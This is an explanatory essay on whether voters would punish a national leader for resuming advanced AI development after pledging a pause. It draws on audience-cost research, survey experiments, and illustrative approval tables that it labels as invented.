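# Whether voters would punish a leader for resuming AI development after a pause

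## The pledge, the reversal and the voters who judge it

A pause on artificial intelligence is a temporary halt or ceiling that a government or company places on the development of the most capable AI systems. Supporters argue that these systems are improving faster than anyone's ability to test and control them, and that a pause would let safety work catch up. Opponents mostly argue that if the United States stops and China carries on, the United States will lose its lead. In 2026 chief executives and heads of government took up the argument, which raises the political question of whether voters would punish or reward a president or prime minister who publicly promised to pause and later resumed development.

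Polls of Americans give some reason to expect that voters would punish a leader for resuming AI development, and some reason to expect that they would not. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% of adults thought AI was developing "too fast", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. But in a late June survey of US adults by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43% said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important. Many people hold both views. Most respondents to the survey behind CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) wanted the country to develop AI faster than China and also wanted development to slow down. A leader who resumed development to keep the US ahead would therefore be doing something that a majority seems to dislike, for a reason that a large minority considers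 important.

### The terms of the question

A *pause pledge* is a national leader's public promise to halt or cap the development of advanced AI for a time. The promise has to be public because voters cannot hold a leader to a private diplomatic assurance. It also has to concern development. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* distinguishes two policies that people often confuse. In the first, the government restricts what companies can put into building a model, for instance by limiting computing power or the use of AI to automate AI research. In the second, companies keep building at full speed but hold back each finished model for longer while they test it. Such release delays do not slow the growth of capabilities, so a promise to impose them is not a pause pledge, though a politician might call it one. Such loose wording would help a leader later, because voters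 who never knew exactly what the leader had promised will find it hard to say when the leader broke the promise.

A *conditional pledge* is a promise to pause AI development only while a named rival, which for an American president is China, also restrains itself. *Resumption* means restarting the development the leader had pledged to pause, whether the leader announces it in a speech or quietly lets a cap lapse.

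An *audience cost* is the support a leader loses at home for saying one thing to the world and then doing another. Some voters may object to the broken promise, while others may dislike the new policy without caring about consistency. Much of the research on audience costs is about telling these two reactions apart.

Voters also differ in how they think a country should treat its rivals. A *hawk* favours strength and pressure, while a *dove* favours restraint and negotiation. President Donald Trump's cabinet has shown a mild version of this split. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured selling American chips to China, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has taken a more hawkish view, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Either a hawk or a dove can be frightened of AI or enthusiastic about it, so the people most likely to forgive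 a resumption need not be the people who like AI.

### What a rival can learn from a promise

Whether American voters would punish a president for resuming AI development matters to China as well as to the United States. Suppose a president pledges a pause and invites China to do the same. Chinese officials cannot see whether the president means it, and their worst outcome is to slow their own laboratories and then watch the Americans restart and pull further ahead. If restarting would not hurt the president at home, a president who planned to drop the promise after six months would have as much reason to make it as one who planned to keep it, and Chinese officials would learn very little from it. If restarting would lose votes, an insincere president would have less reason to make the promise, so Chinese officials would have some reason to believe it.

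Voters might even reward the leader for breaking the pledge. A president could then gain approval twice, first from a worried public for pausing and again for standing up to China by resuming. A rival that foresaw this would trust the pledge even less than one the president could break without losing approval.

When a pledge to pause depends on China's compliance, voters can excuse a leader who resumes because China really did cheat without weakening the pause. Their willingness to do so may even strengthen it, since China would know that cheating would bring back the American programme with public support. But if voters excuse the leader on an accusation alone, the leader can resume at any time by making one. How carefully voters check the accusation therefore matters as much as how much they dislike broken promises.

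Voters could punish a leader for breaking a US-China pause only, or at least mainly, in the United States. In *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026), human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang writes that Washington enters AI talks under the pressures of an open democratic debate, whereas Beijing arrives with a more unified state position. She attributes the difference to the Chinese state's control over public debate, since it censors criticism and has broken up the independent groups that might turn private worry into public pressure. Wang does not discuss audience costs, but her account implies that an American president who resumed development would face hostile reporters, an opposition party and an election, while a Chinese leader who did so could keep much of the news from the public. American officials would therefore need some other reason to trust a Chinese pledge, even if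 American voters reliably punished broken ones.

### Four situations in which a leader might resume

Voters' reactions probably depend on why the leader resumed AI development, or on why they believe the leader did. Four situations cover most of the possibilities.

In the simplest case, *the rival complies and the leader resumes anyway*. China has kept its side of the agreement, no one credibly claims otherwise, and the president restarts development to gain an advantage. Because the leader has no excuse, this is the clearest test of whether voters object to a broken promise. It is also the outcome Chinese officials would fear most. Some hawks might still approve, since resuming while China remains paused would widen the American lead.

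If *the rival is proven to have cheated*, whether the leader has broken the pledge depends on its terms. Proof here means evidence that the leader's domestic opponents also accept, such as inspectors confirming a large training run that China had hidden. If the pledge was conditional, its condition has failed, and the leader can accurately say they broke no promise. If it was unconditional, the leader has broken it, though with a justification that many voters would probably accept.

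*Cheating that the leader alleges and the rival disputes* is a much less clear-cut case, and with AI it may be the most likely one. The governments have so far set up little that could settle such a dispute. After Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, the two governments said that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out. An AI pause would need much more monitoring than that pledge.

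A stronger Chinese model would not prove cheating either. ChinaTalk puts Chinese laboratories six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow so closely. They do so by distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), by reusing efficiency gains that American firms have already proven, by reading published research, and by theft. Several of these channels would stay open during a pause. China could therefore release better systems for some months without breaking its promise, and an American president could cite those systems as evidence of a breach. Voters unable to judge for themselves would have to decide whom to believe, and many would presumably side with their party.

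ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down and keep its lead more easily than many people think, and that it could regulate without necessarily reaching an agreement with China first. If that is right, an unconditional pledge would do less strategic harm than most politicians assume, and "China is overtaking us" would be a weaker excuse for abandoning it. The conclusion rests on uncertain assumptions about how much Chinese firms gain by following American ones. Few voters will read it, and their beliefs about the race may matter more politically than the true size of the gap.

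In the last situation, *the leader resumes for domestic reasons*, such as the economy, even though China may be complying. This differs from simple opportunism because the leader offers voters a justification, telling them that the pause is costing them jobs, growth or savings. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, listed its shares in New York on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Any government pause would now affect ordinary shareholders as well as private investors. A leader under that pressure would also be tempted to talk about China instead, so in practice voters might hear an allegation of cheating rather than the domestic reasons.

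### Where things stood in early December 2026

The most prominent calls to slow down came from the companies. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed him, according to Digital Journal's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei argued that voluntary measures by single companies would not be enough, asked for federal legislation, and announced that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next flagship model. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far beyond human ability a future system could go. None of this amounts to a pause pledge, and a chief executive who lifts a company's delay may annoy customers, staff and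 regulators but does not have to face voters.

Trump has refused to slow AI development, citing China. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes his administration as preferring voluntary safeguards and company self-policing. The main product of that approach is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each firm. The accord does not stop or cap development, and because it is voluntary, a company could leave it without breaking any law. The promises in it come from the companies, so Trump has little of his own word at stake.

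Trump has moved further with Xi than at home. In September the two governments agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). Trump said then that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Ten days later, back from Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ called this a new move for him and noted that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would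 start.

At the same briefing, Trump said he would keep pushing for new data centres, and Bessent has insisted that American laboratories must keep their advantage. Guardrails here are limits on how people build or use AI, and they can coexist with development at full speed. Since September, Trump has softened his objection to guardrails that China shares, but his objection to slowing down has not visibly changed. He and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami.

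If Trump pledged a pause and then dropped it, he would be an awkward test of the theory because the Constitution bars him from being elected to a third term. Voters could punish him only through his approval rating and his party's candidates.

Outside the United States, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has used the strongest language. He told a committee of Parliament on 30 November that the world was at a "tipping point" and that governments urgently needed to agree guardrails. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI at a summit in November 2027. The four guardrails in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* concern human control, openness about risks, independent checks and keeping the technology away from people who would misuse it, and a government could meet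 all four without pausing AI development.

As far as press coverage from October to early December 2026 shows, no government has publicly pledged to pause advanced AI. No leader has therefore resumed development after such a pledge, so there is no direct evidence of how voters would respond.

Researchers instead have to reason from similar cases. Survey experiments are the closest in structure. In these, people read randomly assigned versions of a story about a leader and then say how much they approve. Most of the stories concern military threats that a leader fails to carry out, which is nearly the reverse of promising restraint and then acting. Some experiments also vary what the rival does or compare hawks with doves, which helps show whether voters would accept the excuse that China cheated. Polls measure opinions about AI and China directly, but they mostly ask about policy and seldom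 about broken promises. Past leaders have dropped pledges of restraint in other fields and then faced elections, but so much else was happening that it is hard to say how much the reversal itself hurt them. Evidence on how people vote helps show whether anger about AI would survive a campaign that may be mostly about prices. Nearly all of this material is American, so it suits a question about an American president but leaves the British or French case largely to guesswork.

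## What the theory of audience costs predicts for a promise of restraint

The idea of an audience cost comes from research on military crises, where the broken commitment is usually a threat. Each government knows how much it would risk over the dispute but can only guess how much the other would. Announcing a willingness to fight reveals little, because a government that intends to back down has every reason to announce the same thing. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a government could make its commitments believable by tying its own hands, so that breaking them would be impossible or very damaging to itself. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) traces how that idea spread from nuclear strategy to much of political science.

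### Fearon's argument about threats

*Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) models a crisis as a "war of attrition", a contest in which each side holds out until one gives up. At every moment each leader can attack, back down or escalate, for instance by repeating a threat in public. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and the loss grows as the public confrontation goes on.

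The growing penalty for retreat lets the two sides learn about each other. A leader who cares little about the dispute has a reason to give way early, while the penalty is small. If a leader is still escalating after several rounds, the rival can infer that this leader probably cares enough to fight. Eventually the penalty may grow so large that the leader would rather go to war than retreat, and the rival then does better to concede. If both leaders reach that point before either has learned how determined the other is, they can end up at war.

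In Fearon's model, who backs down in a crisis depends on which leader would be punished more at home for retreating. Military strength that everyone can see has no direct effect once the crisis has begun, because both governments took it into account when they entered. Fearon expected democratic leaders to be punished more, and so predicted that democracies would back down less often and signal their intentions more clearly than dictatorships.

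Fearon also distinguished the audience cost from the ordinary loss involved in conceding. A leader who gives up a disputed territory loses the same thing whether the concession comes on the first day or after months of threats. The audience cost is the additional penalty for taking a public stand and then abandoning it. Fearon assumed that voters would impose this penalty, and later theorists tried to explain why. Some proposed that a bluffing leader ruins the country's reputation for meaning what it says, others that voters take a bluff as a sign of incompetence. Either reason could apply to a president who resumed AI development. Foreign governments might doubt the next American promise, and voters might conclude that the president had not thought the pledge through.

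### Tying hands and sinking costs

Fearon's second article, *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader *ties hands* by creating a cost they will bear only if they renege, and an audience cost is the standard example. A leader *sinks costs* by spending money upfront, for instance on mobilising troops. The money cannot be recovered whatever the leader does next, but a rival can infer that a leader who did not care about the outcome would not have spent it.

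Tying hands is attractive because a leader who keeps the commitment never incurs the audience cost. Fearon thought leaders should generally prefer it, even though it could trap them in a war. But it works only if the cost is large. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when it is small. A state that would not fight can then make the same threat as one that would, and back down if challenged. The rival knows this, so it sometimes tests the threat and sometimes finds that the state meant it. The result is more bluffing and more war than if states had spent money to show their resolve.

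A pause pledge ties the president's hands, because voters may punish the president for breaking the promise, but only if development resumes. Sinking costs would involve, for example, paying to cancel half-built data centres, which is money that no later decision would recover. A real pause would probably involve some of each, because a country that stops training new models gives up growth and revenue for as long as it stops.

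### When the commitment is a promise

Fearon built his 1994 model around threats, but its logic could also apply to promises, since his abstract refers to a "threat or commitment". A pause pledge addressed to China is an *assurance*, a promise to another state not to do something it fears. Researchers call breaking a threat *backing out*, because the leader threatens to act and then does not. Resuming development after a pause pledge is *backing in*, because the leader promises to stay out and then acts.

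Different voters matter when a leader promises restraint instead of making a threat. A public that despises weakness makes a president's threats more believable because it will punish retreat, but it may readily forgive a president who breaks a promise of restraint to get ahead of a rival. Fearon's expectation that democracies signal better therefore does not automatically apply to promises of restraint, which a democracy full of hawks could find hard to make credible.

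It is also harder for voters to see when a leader has broken a promise to pause AI development, and they cannot punish a resumption they have not noticed. If a president threatens to attack should an army cross a border, anyone can see whether the army crossed and whether the attack came. AI development happens inside data centres, and a government could raise a cap gradually, or permit a large training run and call it safety research.

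In Fearon's model, the audience costs of backing down grow with each further stage of a public confrontation. During a pause, they don't grow this way unless the leader keeps renewing the pledge at summits and in speeches, and voters may forget it. Meanwhile, the temptation to resume could grow as better chips increase what the first country to restart stands to gain.

### A worked example

The approval ratings below are invented to illustrate what a president would lose by resuming AI development, and why.

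| What the leader did | What the rival did | Approval (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Never pledged, develops AI | Not relevant | 48 |
| Pledged, keeps the pause | Complies | 55 |
| Pledged, resumes | Complies | 40 |
| Pledged, keeps the pause | Cheats, with proof | 45 |
| Pledged, resumes | Cheats, with proof | 52 |

If the rival complies, resuming development lowers the leader's support from 55 to 40, a loss of 15 points. A leader who is also developing AI but never pledged to pause stands at 48. The 7 points between 55 and 48 are the *policy cost*, the support lost because voters prefer a pause. The 8 points between 48 and 40 are the *inconsistency cost*, the support lost because the leader promised one thing and did another. This division is a little rough, because some of the 55 may be credit for keeping a promise rather than approval of the pause itself.

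Once there is proof that the rival cheated, holding the pause earns only 45, presumably because some voters think the leader is letting the rival get away with it. Resuming earns 52, which is 7 points more.

Most accusations would fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose a share *p* of voters believes that the rival cheated and reacts as though it had been proven, while everyone else reacts as though the rival had complied. The expected cost of resuming is then

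15(1 − *p*) − 7*p* = 15 − 22*p*.

If half the voters believe the charge, a leader who resumes still loses 4 points. On these numbers, the leader would have to convince about 68% of voters (*p* = 15/22) to avoid a loss, and would gain by resuming if more than that believed the charge.

That break-even share assumes that the accusation is already public. A president who privately knows the rival is complying can say nothing, hold the pause and stay at 55. Making a false accusation and resuming gives an approval of 40 + 12*p*, which is at most 52 even if everybody believes the accusation. Inventing a breach therefore always leaves the president less popular than staying silent, although a president who wanted the lead in AI for other reasons might accept a loss of 3 or 4 points to get it. Once someone else, perhaps the opposition party or a newspaper, has made the accusation, the president can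 no longer keep it from voters by staying silent. Holding the pause becomes less popular as more voters believe the accusation, and a president who wanted to keep the pledge could come under pressure to break it.

The example treats believers and doubters as otherwise alike, though the president's own supporters would probably be overrepresented among believers. It also includes no extra penalty for lying, though voters who think a president made up the breach might be angrier than voters who see only a broken promise.

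### Conditional pledges and the fight over the breach

The 52 in the last row best fits a conditional pledge, since a leader who resumes after a real breach has not been inconsistent. Under an unconditional pledge, even voters who accept that China cheated might penalize the broken promise. If they took off 4 points, resuming after proven cheating would score 48 instead of 52, the gain would shrink from 7 points to 3, and the break-even share would rise to 15/18, or about 83%. On these numbers, the conditional wording lowers the share of voters the president must win over by about 15 percentage points.

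A conditional pledge shifts the argument from whether the president broke a promise to whether China did. A trusted body of inspectors would affect voters' reactions more than any wording could. If most voters accepted its findings, *p*, the share who believe the charge, would be close to zero when the rival complied and close to one when it cheated. The president would lose nearly 15 points by resuming without cause and gain nearly 7 by resuming with cause, which is how a conditional pledge should work. Without such a body, *p* may be about the same whether the charge is true or false, and the pledge then restrains the president just as much when China cheats as when it does not.

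### Whether voters care about consistency at all

Critics of Fearon would dispute the example's 8-point inconsistency cost. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) searched international crises since 1945 for leaders who were punished at home for failing to carry out a threat, and found hardly any. They gave four reasons, and each has an equivalent for a pause.

Their main objection is that publics care far more about the substance of a policy than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. The equivalent for AI would be voters who favour rapid development but punish a president for restarting it. If Snyder and Borghard are right, there will be few such voters, and the inconsistency cost in the example falls to zero. A president who resumed while the rival complied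 would then lose only the 7 points of policy cost, and would break even once half of voters believed the rival had cheated.

A president who expects to lose 7 points for resuming has some reason not to resume, whether voters are upset about the broken promise or about the policy. Snyder and Borghard found that audience costs played a secondary part in a few crises where the public was already hawkish, and they say that in those cases the public had pressed the leader into making the threat. A worried public that had demanded a pause would be in a similar position, and public demand seems the most likely reason an American president would pledge a pause at all.

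The rival, though, has good reason to care whether voters object to the policy itself or to the broken promise. If American voters dislike fast AI development, Chinese officials can learn that from opinion polls, and a pledge adds no information. A policy cost also lasts only as long as the opinion behind it. A striking Chinese advance could change American minds within weeks, whereas a dislike of broken promises should be less sensitive to the news. Michael Tomz, whose 2007 survey experiment started much of the later testing, assumed that researchers can separate the two reactions by design, but Snyder and Borghard doubt it.

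Snyder and Borghard also argue that leaders avoid clear commitments. Most threats leave the time, place and trigger vague, so a leader can later say that the opponent's action was not the kind the threat covered, or that a smaller step fulfilled the threat. A president could similarly escape a pause pledge by arguing that a new model falls below the cap or that the pause had achieved its purpose. Reiter goes further and argues that states hardly ever tie their hands over going to war, because they fear being dragged into the wrong one. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough for a member to stay out of a war without violating the treaty.

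Reiter limits his claim to war and allows that leaders may tie their hands more willingly where inflexibility is less dangerous. Falling behind in AI is not obviously as frightening as nuclear war, though some politicians talk about it in similar terms. A pause can also be measured. If it capped the computing power used to train a model, a president who exceeded the cap would have less room to deny breaking a promise than one who had only warned of "grave consequences". But a president who knew this would have good reason to ask for a review date and a national-security exemption.

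Another of Snyder and Borghard's objections is that voters care about their country's standing whether or not the leader has made an explicit threat. In the worked example, support for a leader who keeps the pause after the rival cheats falls from 55 to 45 for this reason. The leader has broken no promise but seems to have let the country be pushed around. This concern gives voters a reason to want the pause ended and does little to protect it. They also argue that authoritarian governments do not see audience costs as audience-cost theorists do. If Chinese officials do not believe that voters would punish an American president for resuming, it makes little difference to them that voters really would.

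### Why the historical record is hard to read

In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen crises between great powers and also found no evidence that audience costs mattered in them. Together with Snyder and Borghard's search, his study is the strongest historical evidence against the theory.

Defenders answer that audience costs would be hard to observe even if they were large. The political scientist Kenneth Schultz made this point in 2001, and *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (Crisman‐Cox and Gibilisco 2018) describes it as the conventional wisdom after two decades of research. If the costs were big enough to observe, leaders would foresee them and never back down after a public threat. The leaders who do back down are those who expected to go unpunished, so historians find mostly unpunished bluffs. Erik Gartzke and Yonatan Lupu added in 2012 that an audience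 cost is a mechanism linking a threat to its result. Records of crises show the threat and the result, but several different mechanisms could have linked them.

The same difficulty applies to AI. If voters would punish resumption severely, presidents who expected to resume would not pledge a pause, and presidents who made the pledge would keep it, so nobody would ever see a president punished. No government had publicly pledged a pause by early December 2026. That is consistent with this explanation, but equally consistent with leaders not wanting a pause, which is roughly what Trump has said about himself.

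An argument that explains away every missing case can protect a theory from any evidence. A review of Reiter's book by PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, calls the lack of clear examples of leaders punished in this way a "red flag". Schultz himself suggested searching the records of crises for leaders worrying about punishment, since the worry should leave traces even when the punishment never comes. Snyder and Borghard did this and still found little, which weakens that argument considerably. Sawada and colleagues, summing up the research in 2026, see evidence consistent with audience costs but much thinner evidence that they are usually large enough to commit a leader to anything. If so, a pledge to pause AI development would make resuming somewhat unpleasant for a president but would not rule it out.

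### When breaking the pledge would bring an enormous gain

A modest penalty can hold a leader to a promise only if the temptation to break it is also modest. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a case where the temptation is large. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that, if it alone acquired AI able to outperform people at nearly all mental work, it would not use that AI to threaten their survival. This pledge is about how a country uses AI, and they explicitly set aside the option of not developing it, but a promise to pause development raises a very similar credibility problem.

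The model is adapted from Fearon's 1997 model. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and State B cannot tell which. A makes a pledge that would cost it *m* to break. B then decides whether to start a preventive war, which would cost each side *c*. If B does not attack, A obtains overwhelming power and chooses whether to use it against B. A restrained A gains nothing by doing so, while an aggressive A gains *V* but incurs the cost *m*. An aggressive A will keep its pledge only if *m* is at least as large as *V*.

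In the basic version, the pledge never helps B tell the two kinds of state apart, because both want to avoid a preventive war and so both make it. In Fearon's crisis, by contrast, leaders who do not care enough drop out and reveal themselves. Here the pledge either makes the cost of reneging large enough to restrain even an aggressive state or has no effect. Patell and Guest find one exception. An aggressive state may refuse to pledge if it is so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than leave its advantage unused, and its refusal reveals that it is aggressive. Even then, *m* has to be at least *V* plus *c*.

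Patell and Guest doubt that voters could impose a cost large enough to make a promise of restraint credible. The gains from overwhelming power could be enormous, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained until it had that power and then break its word. They are also unsure whether American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Foreign governments normally punish a state through later dealings with it, but a state that had outgrown them would have little reason to care. Patell and Guest still expect some cost, because a country that ruled by force would lose its reputation and might have done nearly as well by out-innovating everyone else, but they think it would probably not be enough on its own.

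In their argument, a larger gain from resuming (*V*) gives the leader more reason to resume and voters more reason to forgive it, so the punishment (*m*) shrinks as *V* grows. They also point out that governments change, which applies directly to a pause. A successor who campaigned against the pledge would not be breaking their own word by dropping it, and might win votes by doing so.

An early pause would be an easier case than the one Patell and Guest describe. Resuming would bring some months of extra progress, far short of the ability to dominate the world, and a president might well value a few points of approval more. The problem they describe returns if the pause comes when AI is close to decisive power, which is also when China would most need to believe the pledge. Audience costs are therefore likely to be most useful when the stakes are lowest.

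Patell and Guest prefer measures that do not rely on angry voters. One is to put something valuable where another party can take it, such as AI chips housed in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. Unlike with a sunk cost, the government can avoid this loss by keeping its promise. They admit that this is far from current policy, and that an amount large enough to matter might be too large for any government to accept. They also suggest giving Congress more oversight of military action, partly because a president who defied it would face a higher audience cost. A pause written into law would work similarly, since resuming would require either a vote or openly breaking the law.

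### Leaders without competitive elections

Fearon's reasoning implies that a Chinese promise to pause is less credible than an American one, because Xi Jinping does not answer to voters. Later researchers questioned whether elections are necessary. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that a dictator can face audience costs from the officials and generals around him, provided that they can coordinate to punish him and that foreign governments can see this possibility. Her analysis of military disputes found that democracies were no better than most autocracies at generating such costs. Jessica Chen Weiss found that the Chinese government sometimes permits nationalist protests against foreign countries and sometimes suppresses them. Permitting them signals resolve, because the protesters could turn on the government if it then gave way.

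People judging a Chinese promise may not distinguish between democracies and dictatorships as Fearon did, either. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary*, a survey experiment published in 2026 with 1,404 American participants, studied how people in a threatened country see the leader threatening it. Participants expected the leader to be punished at home for backing down, about as much in a dictatorship as in a democracy. This counts somewhat against Snyder and Borghard's point about foreign perceptions, but the participants were ordinary Americans, and Chinese officials assessing an American promise may think differently.

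Little of this helps with a pause. The protesters Weiss describes punish a government for being soft on foreigners, and they would be more likely to cheer than object if Beijing resumed AI development and overtook the United States. Weeks's mechanism could apply in principle, since senior officials who had staked their careers on an agreement with Washington might resent Xi for breaking it. But American officials would have to foresee that resentment, and they probably could not, because the Chinese system keeps its internal disputes private.

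## Experiments on leaders who break their word

Kenneth Schultz pointed out that leaders mostly break the commitments they expect to get away with breaking, so the historical record makes it hard to measure how much voters punish them for it. Survey experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning respondents to read about a president who either keeps a commitment or breaks it. The two groups are otherwise alike on average, so a difference in approval too large to be chance must come from the story.

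### The president who bluffs

Most of this research copies the design of Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*. American respondents read that a country had sent its army into a neighbouring state. In one version, the president said the United States would stay out, and it did. In another, the president threatened to push the invaders out, but did nothing when the invasion continued. The United States sent no troops in either version, so the difference in approval, 16 percentage points, measures the effect of the unfulfilled threat.

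Tomz also varied the invader's form of government, motive and power, and how far American interests were at stake. The loss of approval appeared across a wide range of these conditions, and it was larger when the president had escalated further before retreating. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72% cited the president saying one thing and doing another. Excluding those who thought the president had incompetently misread the situation lowers the figure to 61%.

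None of Tomz's scenarios matches resuming AI development after a pause, because the president who promises restraint always keeps the promise. Tomz uses that president as the baseline for measuring how much voters disapprove of a president who bluffs.

Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a blog post about a similar experiment, argues that this standard biases the results towards finding audience costs. One possible reason is that a president who says the country will stay out has also made a commitment and kept it. The 16 points may therefore include some credit for keeping one's word as well as a penalty for breaking it.

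The post also reports that American respondents who read about foreign leaders backing down disapproved of them too. If people punished bluffing only because it damages their own country's reputation, they should not mind a foreigner doing it. This suggests that voters could mark a president down for breaking a pause pledge without worrying about what Beijing will think of American promises. But people who dislike bluffing in any country's leader may be judging a character in a story, which is different from deciding how to vote.

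Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that Tomz did not compare the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. They ran two large experiments on representative samples and measured approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war. A president who would lose 16 points by retreating will still retreat if fighting would lose 20. Similarly, if a long pause became unpopular because growth had slowed or China seemed to be catching up, even a large penalty for resuming might not stop a president from doing it.

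### Disapproving of the commitment itself

Some respondents disapprove of a president who bluffs because they think the United States should never have threatened to fight. Tomz's comparison includes this disapproval in the audience cost. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, call it a *belligerence cost*. To separate it from the inconsistency cost, they need a scenario in which the president makes the threat and carries it out.

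Suppose that 50% of respondents approve of the president who stays out, 42% of the one who threatens and fights, and 30% of the one who threatens and retreats. (These numbers are invented.) Tomz's comparison would give an audience cost of 20 points. But the president who fought was consistent and still lost 8 points, so the broken word accounts for the other 12. Kertzer and Brutger concluded from their results that the usual experiments may overestimate how much people care about inconsistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) makes a related criticism of the usual stories, and its subtitle lists incompetence, belligerence and inconsistency as possible reasons for disapproval.

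Kertzer and Brutger also found that the balance between the two costs depends on the audience. Doves objected mostly to the threat, and hawks mostly to the failure to carry it out. The same bluff would therefore hurt a president for different reasons depending on whether the president's supporters are hawks or doves.

Hawks would dislike a pause pledge itself, because they think the United States should never have offered to stop. If an experiment found that a president who pledged a pause and then resumed was less popular than one who developed AI all along, part of the gap might come from hawks who resent the pledge. That part would look like an inconsistency cost, but it would give the president no reason to keep the pledge. The hawks would already be annoyed before the president decided whether to resume, and resuming might win some of them back.

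Doves would dislike the resumption, but they would probably have disliked unrestricted development even if no one had promised to stop it. Hawks care most about leaders standing by a threat, but they are the voters least attached to a promise to pause. Whether they would punish a leader for breaking that promise depends on whether they value consistency or toughness. An experiment that describes a threat cannot show which they value, because a president who carries out a threat is both consistent and tough.

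### Promising to stay out and then going in

Abraham Lincoln declared in his first inaugural address that there would be no invasion of the Southern states, and within months he had ordered an attack on Southern forces in Virginia. Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015), in *Backing Out or Backing In?*, use the episode to argue that if voters care about consistency, they should punish both a president who breaks a promise to stay out of a war and one who fails to carry out a threat to join it.

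Levy and colleagues tested this between June and August 2014 on 2,226 Americans recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The story again began with one country invading another. The president either said the United States would stay out or threatened to send troops if the attack continued. The attack continued, and the president either sent troops or did not. In two further versions, the president changed course after receiving new information about American interests, and military experts agreed with the change. The researchers avoided loaded phrases such as "backed down" and did not say how the war turned out. Each of the six groups had about 370 people.

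The table below gives the share of each group who approved of how the president handled the situation, with the nearest equivalent for AI.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approve | Nearest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We will stay out" | Stayed out | 51% | Pledges a pause and keeps it |
| "We will stay out" | Sent troops | 41% | Pledges a pause and resumes, giving no reason |
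| "We will stay out" | Sent troops after new information | 51% | Pledges a pause and resumes for a reason that experts support |
| Threatened to send troops | Sent troops | 53% | Vows to keep developing AI and does |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out | 29% | Vows to keep developing AI, then pauses |
| Threatened to send troops | Stayed out after new information | 65% | Vows to keep developing AI, then pauses for a reason that experts support |

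Levy and colleagues measured the penalty for inconsistency by comparing presidents who ended up doing the same thing. Among presidents who sent troops, 53% of respondents approved if the president had threatened to do so and 41% if the president had promised not to, so "backing in" lowered approval by 12 points. "Backing out", or staying out after threatening to send troops, lowered it by 22 points. The estimates are imprecise with groups of this size, and the 95% confidence interval for backing in runs from 4 to 19 points, but the difference between the two penalties was statistically significant.

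For a president who has already pledged a pause, the relevant comparison is between keeping the promise (51%) and breaking it (41%). That 10-point loss is close to the 12-point penalty for inconsistency, because respondents hardly cared which policy the president followed as long as it matched what the president had said. Many voters do have a preference about AI policy, so a president who resumed development would also gain or lose support for the policy itself.

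The 12 points may be too high for AI. The president who sent troops as threatened had kept a commitment, so the comparison has the same weakness as Tomz's. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that a president who sent troops without having said anything beforehand might have drawn a different response, but they did not test this. The AI equivalent would be a president who let development continue without ever having pledged anything.

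### The effect of a good reason

New information raised approval of a president who backed in from 41% to 51%, the same as for one who kept the promise. It raised approval of a president who backed out much more, from 29% to 65%, compared with 51% for one who never got involved. The idea came from a 2012 experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz, which found a smaller gain, from 33% to 39%, that was not statistically significant.

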